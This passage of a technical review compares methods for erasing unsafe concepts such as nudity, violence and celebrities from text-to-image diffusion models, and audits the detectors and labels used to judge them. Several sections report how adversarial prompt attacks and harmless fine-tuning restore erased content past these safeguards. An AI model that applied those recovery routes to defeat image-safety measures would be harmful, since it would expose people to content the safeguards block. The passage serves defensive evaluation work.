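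Three experts examined 300 pairs and agreed well on whether the unsafe image showed the intended harm and whether the rewrite removed it, but they didn't check whether the simulated preferences resemble those of real people. For example, one test profile is a 60-year-old Christian woman with depression who bans self-harm and sexual content, but many women who fit that description would choose differently.

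Preferences from real users can be learned. Hu (2026), in *Personalize at Test Time*, gives each user a reward made of shared scores with personal weights:

$$r_u(x) = \sum_k w_{u,k}\, s_k(x)$$

The scores $s_k$ rate an image on dimensions shared by all users, and the weights $w_{u,k}$ come from fitting the Bradley–Terry model to each user's past choices. A short history is enough because each user has only a few weights. On real users' data, the rewards predicted about 77% of the choices Hu had held out, compared with 50% for guessing. Those choices reflected which images people liked, not safety. Learning someone's safety limits this way would also mean showing them images they might find disturbing.

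### Who would set the outer limits

Lei and colleagues propose a "Universal Safety Floor" that no user could lower, and give child sexual abuse material as an example of what it would block. The company running the service would have to define and enforce it. Lei and colleagues inferred people's limits from demographics to build their own dataset, but they advise services to let people state their own limits because such inference can produce stereotypes.

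In the experiments, the researchers decided which categories users could control before any user stated a preference. They treated hate, harassment, violence, self-harm, sexual content, shocking content and propaganda as matters of personal preference, but blocked illegal activity, intellectual property and political content for everyone. Many people would find it odd that a user may allow hateful images but not political ones.

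PSA doesn't enforce the floor either. Its personalised training leaves out the three universal categories, and the frozen base model can still generate them. A service would need to erase that content from the shared weights or block it with a separate filter. It would also need to verify profiles, since a child could claim to be 35. If the weights were public, anyone could supply a permissive profile or remove the extra branch.

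*Unified Safe In-context Image Generation in Multimodal Diffusion Transformers* (2026) recommends automatically suppressing clearly impermissible content and using context-aware moderation or human oversight for medical, artistic, educational and journalistic images. This lets people consider an image's purpose in difficult cases, but it leaves open who decides what is clearly impermissible.

### Why fast models need a different error

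Many image generators now use distilled models that need only two to eight denoising steps instead of 50 or more. In *Enabling Preference-driven Unlearning in Few-step Distilled Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Patel, Fang and colleagues argue that DUO and AlignGuard don't suit these models because both methods measure preferences through errors in predicted noise. They propose consistency-enforced preference-driven unlearning (CePU) instead.

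In an ordinary diffusion model, a noise prediction also gives an estimate of the clean latent:

$$\hat z_0 = \frac{z_t - \sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\,\epsilon_\theta(z_t)}{\sqrt{\alpha_t}}$$

Substituting the formula for the noisy latent shows that the two errors are proportional:

$$\lVert z_0 - \hat z_0\rVert_2^2 = \frac{1-\alpha_t}{\alpha_t}\,\lVert\epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(z_t)\rVert_2^2$$

Diffusion-DPO relies on this link when it uses noise error in place of likelihood.

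Some distilled models produce their output differently. A latent consistency model mixes the estimate with the noisy latent:

$$f_\theta(z_t) = c_{\text{skip}}(t)\,z_t + c_{\text{out}}(t)\,\hat z_0$$

Suppose the clean latent is the single number 1, the noisy latent is 2, and the model predicts the noise perfectly, so $\hat z_0 = 1$. With $c_{\text{skip}} = 0.2$ and $c_{\text{out}} = 0.8$, the output is $0.2 \times 2 + 0.8 \times 1 = 1.2$, which is wrong even though the noise error is zero. The old relation holds only when $c_{\text{skip}} = 0$ and $c_{\text{out}} = 1$, so the size of the problem depends on how far a model's coefficients are from those values.

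Measuring the error in the output directly would fix this mismatch, but Patel and colleagues found that this approach still erased concepts poorly. They think it fails because it ignores how distilled models learn to generate images in so few steps. A consistency model learns to produce the same clean image from any point along a denoising path, so it can skip most of the denoising steps.

### Rewarding agreement between steps

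CePU measures how much the model's output changes between two nearby noise levels. It takes one image, adds the same noise at two strengths, and compares the two clean images that the model predicts:

$$\delta_\theta(z_t) = f_\theta(z_t) - f_\theta(z_{t-k})$$

The gap $k$ is 20 out of 1,000 noise levels. CePU then compares this change with the reference model's:

$$\Delta^C(x) = \lVert\delta_\theta(z_t)\rVert_2^2 - \lVert\delta_{\text{ref}}(z_t)\rVert_2^2$$

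The full loss puts $\Delta^C$ where Diffusion-DPO has the noise errors, and adds a retention term:

$$L = -\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma\big(-\beta\,[\Delta^C(x^+) - \Delta^C(x^-)]\big)\big] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}\,\lVert f_\theta(z_t^+, c_{\text{safe}}) - f_{\text{ref}}(z_{t-k}^+, c_{\text{safe}})\rVert_2^2$$

The first term trains the model's predictions to agree across noise levels for the safe image and disagree for the unsafe one, relative to the reference model. During each update, the prediction at the lower noise level stays fixed as a target.

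The retention term uses only the safe image $x^+$ and its neutral prompt. It trains the new model's output to match the original model's prediction at a slightly lower noise level. DUO's penalty applies only to pure noise, but CePU's can cover the whole range of noise levels because the retention images don't contain the target.

The justification for the new error starts from an exact identity. If a path from the clean latent to $z_t$ is split into $m$ steps, the changes between neighbouring predictions add up to the total error. Squaring that sum gives

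$$\lVert f_\theta(z_t) - z_0\rVert_2^2 = \sum_{j=1}^{m}\lVert\delta_j\rVert_2^2 + 2\sum_{j<k}\delta_j\cdot\delta_k$$

Patel and colleagues keep the first sum and drop the second, which measures how changes at different steps reinforce or cancel each other. Calculating the second sum would require every pair of steps along the path, but one randomly chosen step is enough to estimate the first.

Dropping it can reverse the result, as their example shows. Suppose the trained model's predictions change by 1 and then by −1, so the errors cancel to a total of 0. The reference model's predictions change by 0 and then by 1, for a total error of 1. The trained model is better, but CePU would score it as worse because its squared changes add up to 2 and the reference model's add up to 1. CePU's score and the full score are sure to agree on which model is better when the dropped part is smaller than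 the part CePU keeps. Patel and colleagues call their reward a heuristic and rely on experiments to support it.

### Erasing celebrities

Patel and colleagues tested CePU on two versions of DreamShaper, a community model based on Stable Diffusion, and on SD-Turbo. For each celebrity, they made 64 SDEdit pairs from prompts that were identical except that one used the celebrity's name and the other used "a man" or "a woman". They then used a face classifier to measure how often the target was recognised and, to test preservation, how often four other celebrities were. Each cell gives the target's rate, followed by the rate for the others.

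| Method | DreamShaper 8, Angelina Jolie | DreamShaper 8, Brad Pitt | DreamShaper 7, Angelina Jolie | DreamShaper 7, Brad Pitt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 60.9% / 68.0% | 57.8% / 68.0% | 79.7% / 69.1% | 62.5% / 69.1% |
| DUO | 0% / 26.2% | 0% / 28.1% | 28.1% / 42.2% | 12.5% / 41.8% |
| AlignGuard | 0% / 32.8% | 1.6% / 46.9% | 34.4% / 54.3% | 18.8% / 55.9% |
| CePU | 0% / 55.1% | 0% / 58.6% | 18.8% / 49.6% | 7.8% / 57.0% |

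These rows use $\beta = 250$ for DUO and AlignGuard and $\beta = 1{,}000$ for CePU. At 250, CePU preserved the other celebrities on DreamShaper 8 about as badly as DUO did. But the same $\beta$ doesn't mean the same strength when the losses measure different errors, so it is fairer to compare each method's best results. On DreamShaper 8, DUO at $\beta = 500$ preserved 59.8% of the other celebrities but still drew a recognisable Jolie 29.7% of the time. No setting of DUO or AlignGuard removed her completely while preserving the others as well as CePU did. CePU's advantage was smaller on DreamShaper 7, where AlignGuard preserved more of the others when erasing Jolie.

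The experiments don't show how much of this comes from the consistency error and how much from the retention term. The retention term trains on neutral portraits of men and women, which probably helps preserve other faces. Adding the same term to DUO would be a useful test. The celebrity test used only ordinary prompts, so CePU might still fail under attack, as DUO did in the tests by Nguyen and colleagues.

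### Erasing nudity

The nudity test counts exposed body parts in images generated from six prompt sets, including I2P and several designed to get around safeguards. The LPIPS scores are for harmless prompts.

| Method | DreamShaper 8, detections | LPIPS | DreamShaper 7, detections | LPIPS | SD-Turbo, detections | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3,120 | 0 | 2,554 | 0 | 876 | 0 |
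| DUO, β = 100 | 301 | 0.054 | 302 | 0.041 | 98 | 0.084 |
| AlignGuard, β = 100 | 217 | 0.101 | 255 | 0.042 | 16 | 0.137 |
| CePU, β = 500 | 130 | 0.083 | 202 | 0.033 | 6 | 0.079 |
| CePU, β = 1,000 | 225 | 0.035 | 659 | 0.012 | 66 | 0.040 |

CePU has the better trade-off on all three models. On DreamShaper 8 at $\beta = 1{,}000$, it left about as many detections as AlignGuard did but changed harmless images a third as much. But DUO removed about 90% of detections on each model and AlignGuard removed 98% on SD-Turbo, so the older error works better on fast models than the argument against it would lead one to expect.

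SD-Turbo doesn't fit the theory neatly because its developers distilled it without training for consistency, but CePU still worked very well on it. Patel and colleagues conclude that the error they define captures something more general about few-step models, though the retention term could also explain part of the result. CePU still worked when they cut generation to a single step.

### Erasing objects

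There is no obvious safe counterpart to a garbage truck or a golf ball. For objects, CePU drops the preferred image from the preference term, as NPO does, and trains on pictures of the target alone:

$$-\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma(\beta\,\Delta^C(x^-))\big]$$

The retention term remains, but it now uses images of the classes to keep. Patel and colleagues erased the ten Imagenette classes one at a time on DreamShaper 8, and adapted DUO and AlignGuard similarly.

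| Method | Target recognised | Other classes recognised | LPIPS, other classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 64.1% | 62.2% | 0 |
| DUO | 14.5% | 61.7% | 0.063 |
| AlignGuard | 17.5% | 59.4% | 0.236 |
| FADE | 0.1% | 59.3% | 0.121 |
| CePU | 0% | 60.9% | 0.090 |

DUO's results varied widely between objects, which its average does not show. It removed garbage trucks and gas pumps completely but left golf balls recognisable in 55% of images. FADE, which fine-tunes the model with a term to protect neighbouring concepts, came close to CePU without using preferences.

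CePU had an advantage because it trained on the same nine classes that the test checked. The result is good evidence that it can protect a known list, but weaker evidence that it can protect objects nobody thought to include. In a harder test, CePU erased German shepherds completely, and recognition of five similar dog breeds fell only from 79.0% to 77.8%, though those breeds were probably on the retention list too.

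### The cost of editing a fast model

A developer could instead erase the concept from the slow model and then distil that model again. Patel and colleagues compared the two approaches for erasing nudity on Stable Diffusion 1.5. Erasing with DUO and then distilling left 20 detections on I2P, while applying CePU to the distilled model left 19. The CLIP scores were almost identical.

The second distillation took about 24 hours on four A5000 graphics cards. CePU took about 15 minutes on one, which reduces computing time by a factor of several hundred. The other preference methods also finish within 15 minutes, so the reduction comes from editing the distilled model directly, not from CePU's new loss.

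Patel and colleagues erased only one target at a time. They left violence, hate, self-harm and multi-concept erasure to later work, so it is still unknown whether CePU could erase anything like AlignGuard's 723 concepts on a fast model.

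## What the labels, detectors and preference models contribute and get wrong

Before erasing a concept from an image model, a developer must decide which images count as unsafe. The methods described so far base this decision on very different sources.

| Method | Who or what decides that an image is unsafe | Examples used | What it needs to know about concepts to keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| KPOP | The concept's name, as the original model interprets it | No images | Nothing, but it preserves far more with a list of classes |
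| PromptGuard | The researchers, who checked machine-made pairs by hand | 789 unsafe prompts with image pairs | 200 harmless prompts |
| Co-Erasing | The concept's name | 200 generated images, or 50 for a style | Nothing |
| EBSG | Whoever writes the keywords and picks the images | A few keywords and images per family | A safe replacement for each family |
| HFI | Raters who follow the researchers' guidelines | 650 responses for nudity, 40 rankings per artist | Nothing |
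| DUO | The researchers' prompts, plus NudeNet for nudity | 256 pairs for nudity, 64 for each kind of violence | The safe half of each pair |
| AlignGuard | A language model that writes the captions | 15,690 training pairs | A safe caption for each unsafe one |
| PSA | A language model that guesses what simulated users would ban | 1,000 simulated users | What each user allows |
| CePU | The researchers' prompts | 64 pairs per celebrity | Neutral portraits, or images of the classes to keep |

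Most of these methods require little information about what to keep. For comparison, when Kim and colleagues used the older method UCE to erase one artist's style, they gave it the names of 1,733 other artists to preserve.

### Preferences that nobody expressed

HFI is the only method in the table that learns from ratings by a group of people. DUO always labels the image made with the safe prompt as the preferred one in each pair, without anyone comparing the two. AlignGuard works the same way, and Liu and colleagues say they generated their preferences automatically to avoid expensive human annotation.

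Labels like these carry less information than votes. If 80% of people prefer the safe image in a pair, the Bradley–Terry formula fits best when the two rewards differ by $\log(0.8/0.2) = 1.39$. If the safe image wins every time, no finite difference fits best, because a wider gap always lowers the loss further. How far the model moves then depends on β, the learning rate and when training stops. The labels also give a slightly suggestive picture the same weight as an explicit one. This may matter little for plain nudity, where most people would probably agree with a label based on the prompt, but it matters more for harassment or hate, where people disagree.

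Automatic labels can also be wrong. When the original Stable Diffusion 1.5 generated images from AlignGuard's unsafe test captions, Q16 and NudeNet flagged only 51% of them. Some of the unflagged images were probably harmless, so some of the pairs made this way compare two harmless pictures (roughly half of them, if the detectors are right). The detectors probably also missed some harmful images, which would make AlignGuard's final rate of 7% too low.

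### The same detector at both ends

Park and colleagues use NudeNet twice, first to filter DUO's training pairs and then to score the edited model.

A detector's blind spot can therefore affect both training and evaluation. Suppose NudeNet fails to recognise nudity in paintings. The filter would discard painted nudes from the unsafe examples, so the model would never train against them. It might also accept a painted nude as a safe image, which would teach the model to prefer it. In the final test, any painted nudes the model still generated would count as successes.

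A detector that recognises only photographic nudes could overstate how much training has erased. For example, if the original model generates 80 photographic and 20 painted nudes, and training removes 90% of the photographic ones and none of the painted ones, 28 remain. The detector finds 8 of them, down from 80, so it measures a 90% reduction when the true reduction is 72%.

The choice of labels creates a more certain gap between the two tests. Park and colleagues do not count exposed buttocks as nudity in DUO's test, but Kim and colleagues do in HFI's, so the same picture could be a successful defence in one and a failure in the other.

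This circularity probably doesn't explain most of DUO's success. The prompts mostly determine the pairs, and the training never uses NudeNet's score as a reward, so the model isn't trained to evade the detector. If the detector missed nudity at random, every method would benefit about equally and the ranking would stay the same. For violence, the paper describes no filter on the pairs, and GPT-4o scores the results. DUO did less well on violence, as expected if its nudity scores were inflated, but violence is also harder to erase.

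AlignGuard has a milder version of the problem, because it used Q16 and NudeNet both to check that its new captions led to harmful images and to measure success. PSA used GPT-4.1-mini both to infer the simulated users' limits and to judge whether the images stayed within them.

For an independent check, people who don't know which model made each image would rate a random sample from the original and edited models, including images that the detector passed. They would also record whether each picture still showed a recognisable scene. If they looked at 300 images that the detector had passed and found no nudity, the developer could be 95% confident that no more than about 1% of such images contained it. Kim and colleagues' raters took 10 to 15 seconds per image, so one person could check 300 in about an hour. A second detector would be faster, but if both had learned from photographs, they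 might miss the same paintings.

### How often the detectors are wrong

The broadest audit, *UnsafeBench* (Qu, Shen and colleagues, 2024), tested eight classifiers on about 10,000 hand-labelled images, some real and some AI-generated. The classifiers included NudeNet, Q16 and three built on general vision-language models. Each received an F1 score, which combines the share of flagged images that are unsafe with the share of unsafe images that the classifier flags, and has a maximum of 1. The average F1 was close to 0.8 for sexual and shocking images but below 0.6 for hate, harassment and self-harm.

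NudeNet did worse on AI-generated images than on real ones, which is a serious weakness in a tool that researchers use to test image generators. Its developers trained it on real pictures, and Qu and colleagues found that artistic depictions of unsafe content and grids of several pictures could confuse such classifiers. NudeNet may well misclassify the painted nudes in the example above. Q16 has a broader target, since it sorts images into morally positive and negative. It compares each image with two learned soft prompts, which are much like the learned prompts used for erasure.

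Detectors also differ in how much of a model's output they flag as unsafe. In figures Kim and colleagues compiled for images generated from I2P's sexual prompts, NudeNet flagged 16.7% of the images, Q16 flagged 21.8%, and Stable Diffusion's built-in safety checker blocked 70.0%. Xie and colleagues describe the checker as blocking an image when its embedding is too close to that of a listed concept. Some difference is reasonable because the three tools detect different things, but with a gap this large, a rate of unsafe images is hard to interpret unless the paper names the detector.

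The same classifier can score differently on the same benchmark. Google reported an F1 of 64.2% for its image-safety model ShieldGemma-2 on UnsafeBench's sexual images. *KidsNanny* (2026) measured 76.7% and suggests that the threshold, the prompt or the choice of test images may explain the difference.

Detectors also misjudge some kinds of pictures more often than others. *An Art-centric perspective on AI-based content moderation of nudity* (2024) tested three classifiers on artistic nudes from WikiArt and counted every "unsafe" verdict as a mistake. Two of the three flagged pictures of women significantly more often than pictures of men, and works from before the 20th century had the highest error rates. An erasure method that relied on such a classifier could suppress harmless pictures of women more than those of men. DUO's stronger setting changed pictures of women far more than pictures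 of men, although the training images may also have contributed.

### Do vision-language judges do better?

NudeNet flagged ordinary swimwear as unsafe and classified images that had collapsed into noise as safe. To address these faults, Kil and colleagues replaced it with Qwen3-VL, an open vision-language model that sorts images into the four categories used in EBSG's tests. They collected 1,662 votes from 20 people and compared the majority vote with the model's labels on 328 images that had at least three votes.

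Qwen3-VL matched the majority on 82.6% of images when safe and partly unsafe counted as one rating, and on 62.2% when they were separate. With the two combined, agreement was 93.0% for sexual content but only 70.0% for harassment. Each content type had only about 40 images, so the true figure for harassment could plausibly be from about 55% to 82%.

The published precision and recall figures are enough to work out where the errors fell:

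| Majority view | Qwen3-VL: safe or partly unsafe | Qwen3-VL: fully unsafe | Qwen3-VL: irrelevant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe or partly unsafe (211) | 160 | 51 | 0 |
| Fully unsafe (34) | 2 | 32 | 0 |
| Irrelevant (83) | 2 | 2 | 79 |

Qwen3-VL missed only two of the 34 images that raters judged fully unsafe, but the raters disagreed with 53 of the 85 images it labelled fully unsafe. Its labels would therefore put the violation rate on this sample at 26%, while the raters' labels give 10%. This makes it useful for screening but a poor measure of the absolute rate. A method that had removed every serious violation could still appear to leave many, and the safety rates in Kil and colleagues' tests are probably too low overall.

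Changing the model used to score images can also reverse the ranking of two safeguards. Kil and colleagues scored the same images with Qwen3-VL and with the older detectors. On one set of adversarial nudity prompts, NudeNet flagged 9.3% of EBSG's images and 6.0% of those from a combination of two other safeguards, SAFREE and SGF. Qwen3-VL found full nudity in 2.6% of EBSG's images and 25.8% of the combination's. For self-harm, Q16 flagged 13.3% of the images from SLD's strongest setting, but Qwen3-VL rated only 5.0% of them safe or partly unsafe. Many of the rest presumably showed nothing relevant to the prompt, and Q16 doesn't check relevance.

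Kil and colleagues acknowledge that a change in ranking doesn't show which judge is right. They also designed both EBSG and the rubric under which it does best. Ratings of the same images by people outside the team would help show which judge is right.

Vision-language models used to label preferences also often give both images in a pair the same score. On 672 pairs from the MJ-Bench benchmark, Qwen3-VL tied more than half and picked the safer image in 94.7% of the rest. GPT-4o tied about 65% and was right on all the others. Training on people's preferences does not necessarily teach a model which images are safe. PickScore, a preference model trained on people's choices between generated images, picked the safer image in only 42.2% of the pairs it decided, which is worse than guessing.

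### Five raters and a reward model

To measure how well HFI's five nudity raters agreed, Kim and colleagues used kappa, which corrects for the agreement that chance would produce:

$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

Here $P_o$ is the observed agreement and $P_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Fleiss' version, which estimates chance agreement from how often the raters used each label, gave 0.50. Randolph's version, which assumes that every label is equally likely, gave 0.67. If both describe the final yes-or-no labels, two raters agreed on about 84% of images. Fleiss' kappa is lower because one answer was much more common than the other, which raises the agreement expected by chance.

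That is moderate agreement on a fairly simple question, and Kim and colleagues found that written guidelines had raised it. UnsafeBench reached a similar level, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.47, although its annotators were three of the paper's authors working from shared definitions.

The 650 responses covered 450 images, so at least 250 images, more than half, had only one rating. The reward model can smooth out some individual mistakes because it learns a pattern across all the images, but it can't replace the missing second ratings.

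Kim and colleagues compared the reward model with NudeNet and found an AUROC of 0.882. Given a random image that NudeNet labels unsafe and a random one it labels safe, the reward model scores the unsafe one higher about 88% of the time. The two therefore largely agree, but the AUROC doesn't measure which is better. Where they differ, the reward model may have learned from people to make a distinction that NudeNet misses, such as between a beach photograph and a sexual pose, or it may be wrong. Kim and colleagues favour the first explanation. Testing it would require ratings that were not used to train the reward model.

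### The cost of labels, and whose judgement they encode

A large company could easily afford to label the data that external guidance needs, so Xie and colleagues' worry that this need will make the approach hard to scale seems exaggerated if it is about cost. DUO gained little from more than 64 pairs, and HFI's raters received about $5 each. At 10 to 15 seconds per response, 650 responses take two to three hours, so one person would need roughly a working year to collect that many for each of AlignGuard's 723 concepts.

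Automation reduces the manual work further. When Kil and colleagues replaced EBSG's hand-edited keywords with unedited ones from a language model, its average safety rate fell only from 73.6% to 69.8%. Tuning the thresholds for each harm mattered more than editing the keywords, since the rate was 66.0% when every harm shared one set. Each new concept may therefore add more work in choosing settings and checking results than in collecting labels. Rating disturbing images is also hard on the people who do it, so Qu and colleagues did all their own labelling to spare others from seeing the pictures.

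Deciding whose judgement the labels should represent is much harder. More raters would make an average more precise, but they wouldn't settle a real disagreement. If 60% of people think an image is unsafe, a majority vote will label it unsafe however many people take part, and the label won't reflect the views of the other 40%.

Labeling instructions often determine the label before anyone votes. HFI's guidelines made no exception for context when genitals or female breasts were exposed, so a rater who followed them had to mark a nude in a famous painting as unsafe, even though this was one of the hard cases that motivated the method. *An Art-centric perspective on AI-based content moderation of nudity* treats that same label as an error. The two papers define a correct label differently, so no improvement in the detector could satisfy both.

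With synthetic labels, such choices are easier to overlook. A language model generated AlignGuard's list of harmful concepts, which includes "leftist" under hate. The instructions for writing captions require an offensive interpretation of any ambiguous word, and one resulting caption describes "extreme leftists" slaughtering people in the street. Suppressing the violence in that caption is sensible, but a political label is a strange entry on a list of harms. Liu and colleagues test image quality with everyday captions, which are unlikely to reveal whether the training also changed how the model draws a peaceful left-wing rally.

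## Whether concepts are removed, and how far the methods can be controlled and understood

Even if every label were right, an edited model might still be able to draw the concept it was edited to remove. *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (Lu, Kriplani et al., 2025) describes two ways a model can stop drawing a church when someone types "church". In guidance-based avoidance, the edit disturbs how the prompt steers the picture, and what the model learned about churches may survive. In destruction-based removal, the edit makes churches unlikely whatever the prompt, and may remove them altogether.

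Ordinary prompts can't show whether erasure removed the concept of a church or only stopped those prompts from producing one, because the model draws a coherent picture without a church in both cases. It also draws a coherent picture when given a string of random letters, so a picture without a church is weak evidence that the model can no longer draw one.

### Looking for what is left

Lu and colleagues therefore test edited models in several other ways:

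- **Searching for an input.** An optimiser looks for text or learned vectors that make the model produce the target.
- **Giving visual context.** The model fills in a missing part of a picture of the target, or finishes a picture that the original model began.
- **Changing the path.** Extra randomness during denoising lets the model reach images it would otherwise miss.
- **Adding a classifier.** A classifier that recognises the target steers the generation.
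- **Following the replacement.** The researchers track what the model draws instead of the target as the edit gets stronger.

Lu and colleagues tested seven methods for erasing ten objects and three painting styles from Stable Diffusion 1.4. The methods included ESD, UCE, RECE, plain gradient ascent, Task Vector and STEREO. Task Vector trains a model to draw the target more often, then moves the original weights in the opposite direction. STEREO searches for prompts that bring the target back and trains against them. The table gives the share of images in which a classifier recognised the target, except in the last column.

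| Method | Ordinary prompt | Learned input | Unfinished picture | Extra randomness | Unrelated concepts recognised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 4.4% | 71.2% | 62.1% | 21.9% | 75.0% |
| ESD-x | 3.6% | 65.9% | 54.8% | 30.7% | 71.3% |
| RECE | 4.0% | 58.2% | 45.4% | 13.0% | 71.7% |
| ESD-u | 1.0% | 31.8% | 36.9% | 27.7% | 70.4% |
| Task Vector | 2.2% | 6.2% | 6.1% | 11.0% | 60.4% |
| STEREO | 0.0% | 6.3% | 21.2% | 1.1% | 52.8% |
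| Gradient ascent | 0.6% | 0.6% | 3.2% | 2.7% | 52.2% |

All seven methods appear to erase the target concept when tested with ordinary prompts, but their results differ sharply on the other tests. The three methods that best resisted learned inputs also damaged unrelated concepts the most.

The two categories don't divide the methods cleanly, as Lu and colleagues acknowledge. A model that passes one test may fail another. STEREO resisted learned inputs well but completed about a fifth of the pictures that the original model had begun. RECE produced the target in only 7.2% of cases when the optimiser searched for text, but in 58.2% when the optimiser learned a vector.

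Some of these rates are also hard to interpret. An unfinished picture already contains information about the church, because the original model has laid it out. A model that had never seen a church would be a better baseline than the unedited model, because it would show how much that information contributes to the rate. The randomness test keeps the best of several attempts, so its rates will be higher than those from a single attempt.

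### What this means for guidance from outside

None of the seven methods takes its target from an auxiliary prompt, a reference image, ratings or preference pairs, so any conclusion about methods that do has to come from how they work and from other tests.

KPOP is designed to avoid the target concept rather than remove it, since it trains the model to generate the target again when someone supplies the key. PromptGuard doesn't change the weights. Co-Erasing uses ESD's loss, and HFI's own erasure method trains only the cross-attention layers, as ESD-x does, so both probably leave much of the concept in the model.

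In theory, DUO seems closer to removal. Its term for the unsafe image is a restrained form of gradient ascent, but even perfect DPO training would only make that image rarer. In tests by Nguyen and colleagues, attacks brought back objects and celebrities in 60% to 75% of images from DUO models, similar to the results for UCE and ESD-x with learned inputs. The same attacks mostly failed for nudity, so DUO may well come close to removing one concept while only hiding another.

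Lu and colleagues found that gradient ascent and Task Vector tend to replace an erased concept with one consistent substitute, while ESD gives varied ones. Looking at the substitute would reveal little about DUO, because its training pairs teach the model what to generate instead, such as a dressed person. A consistent substitute would therefore not show that nudity had been removed from the model.

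*Unlearn in Context* (2026) offers some evidence that defining the target more broadly erases it more thoroughly. It uses AP, the method from KPOP's group, to erase a concept across many contexts instead of through one fixed phrase. Under the randomness test, the recovery score fell from 39.6% to 14.9%. Varied image pairs might help in a similar way, but this experiment varied the text.

### How the methods rank

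Benchmarks not meant to promote a particular method mostly leave this class out. *eval-unlearn* (Mansi, Raghavan and colleagues, 2026) compares 12 techniques for erasing nudity, and *Comprehensive Evaluation and Analysis for NSFW Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compares 13 on nudity, violence and horror. Neither includes KPOP, DUO or AlignGuard. The eval-unlearn software accepts new methods as plug-ins, so adding them should be fairly easy.

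Chen and colleagues found that more training data did little for most methods, which agrees with DUO's results beyond 64 pairs. They also found that adversarial training gave the clearest gain in robustness, though methods that act on the model's understanding of images did reasonably well. Better erasure often reduced image quality. *Holistic Unlearning Benchmark* (2024) covers 33 concepts and six kinds of measurement, and found no method that was best on all six.

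Comparisons that do include DUO come from researchers with a competing method. *Push–Pull Attentional Anchoring for Diffusion Concept Erasure* (Chatthee, Sompong and colleagues, 2026) compares DUO with older methods and with its own, PPAA. PPAA changes the target concept's keys and values while keeping them close to those of a broader anchor concept. The table shows the nudity results on Stable Diffusion 1.4. UnlearnDiff and CCE are attacks that optimise the input. CMMD measures how much the edited model's images differ from the original model's, and lower is better.

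| Method | Before attack | After UnlearnDiff | After CCE | CMMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 26% | 92% | 69% | 13.94 |
| UCE | 41% | 92% | 79% | 4.05 |
| DUO | 2% | 47% | 1% | 6.44 |
| STEREO | 0% | 8% | 4% | 139.47 |
| PPAA | 8% | 83% | 20% | 1.43 |

DUO resisted both attacks much better than ESD and UCE. Chatthee and colleagues write that DUO and STEREO both "significantly compromise preservation", but DUO's CMMD is less than half of ESD's and less than a twentieth of STEREO's. PPAA had a better trade-off than DUO for celebrities, painting styles and characters such as Mickey Mouse.

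They blame DUO's loss, which makes the model denoise the target less accurately without requiring the content to change, so a picture could get worse and still show the target. That is a reasonable explanation for celebrities, whose safe counterparts look so similar, but it doesn't fit well with a nudity rate of 2%. They also use DUO's penalty on pure noise in PPAA.

Of the studies covered here, only Patel and colleagues compare both DUO and AlignGuard with several older methods. The unedited version of DreamShaper 8, a fast model, produced 3,120 nudity detections.

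| Method | Nudity detections | LPIPS, harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|
| UCE | 922 | 0.192 |
| ESD-u | 648 | 0.274 |
| CA | 152 | 0.341 |
| FADE | 57 | 0.413 |
| DUO | 301 | 0.054 |
| AlignGuard | 217 | 0.101 |

CA and FADE removed more nudity than the two preference methods, but changed harmless images several times as much. UCE and ESD-u removed less nudity than both preference methods and changed harmless images more. DUO, a preference method, compared less well with FADE on celebrities. On DreamShaper 7, FADE removed Angelina Jolie completely and kept 43.4% of the other celebrities recognisable, while DUO left her recognisable in 28.1% of images and kept 42.2% of the others recognisable.

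Preference pairs therefore have a good record of erasing nudity, except in the test where RECE erased far more than DUO at the same image quality. The case for using them to erase individual people or objects is much weaker. None of these comparisons include KPOP, so its ranking still depends on results from its own group.

### Results on newer models

Most of this evidence comes from Stable Diffusion 1.4, which is years behind current image generators. Park and colleagues showed that DUO can work on Stable Diffusion 3, and AlignGuard worked on SDXL with some loss of quality. *Consistency-Preserving Concept Erasure via Unsafe-Safe Pairing and Directional Fisher-Weighted Adaptation* (2026), another method based on pairs, also transferred to SDXL and FLUX.1-dev, but those tests covered only nudity.

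Chatthee and colleagues ran a small test on FLUX with Barack Obama, Van Gogh and Mickey Mouse as targets. A classifier still found the target in 33% of UCE's images and none of ESD's, but ESD's CMMD (lower is better) was 1,512 against 268 for UCE. Both older methods thus kept the weaknesses they had shown on earlier models. The test left out DUO and the other preference methods, so it is still unknown whether their advantage on nudity carries over to FLUX.

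### Concepts that return after harmless fine-tuning

An erased concept can also return by accident, without an attack, when a user trains the edited model on something unrelated, such as photographs of a pet. Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Erased but Recoverable*, erased "gun" from Stable Diffusion and then used DreamBooth, a common way of adding a new subject, to teach the model a particular dog from four pictures. Each cell shows the rate before and after the DreamBooth training.

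| Method | Guns, basic test | Guns, UnlearnDiff attack |
|---|---|---|
| ESD | 2% → 24% | 20% → 51% |
| UCE | 8% → 10% | 36% → 48% |
| Co-Erasing | 0% → 14% | 10% → 48% |
| SHACE without protected heads | 0% → 34% | 4% → 44% |
| SHACE | 0% → 6% | 10% → 16% |

Co-Erasing, the image-guided method, had one of the best initial results but lost most of its advantage under attack. SHACE, Li and colleagues' own method, follows the training objective of their earlier TICoE but leaves 30 attention heads unchanged. The version of SHACE without protected heads is therefore the closest available test of TICoE, and after four dog pictures it generated more guns than ESD did. Reference images evidently helped suppress the gun at first but did not make the suppression last.

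*Erased but Recoverable* attributes the concept's return to heads that ordinary fine-tuning hardly alters. Their outputs stay closer to the original model's after fine-tuning, so an edit stored in them may be easy to undo. The ablation only partly supports this, because protecting 30 random heads also kept the basic rate at 4% after fine-tuning. Protecting random heads gave worse results under attack (42%), but the results were already worse before fine-tuning (34%).

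*SPQR* (Alam, Saadi and colleagues, 2025) tested eleven erasure methods, none from this class, after fine-tuning on harmless data. RECE and UCE kept their safety best when the data were general photographs and captions. STEREO and AdvUnlearn, which both train against attacks, ranked near the bottom. UCE still outperformed ESD on SDXL and Stable Diffusion 3, so the pattern isn't limited to older models.

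The size of the effect in *SPQR* is uncertain. Its robustness score is

$$R = \frac{1}{1+e^{\Delta_h}}$$

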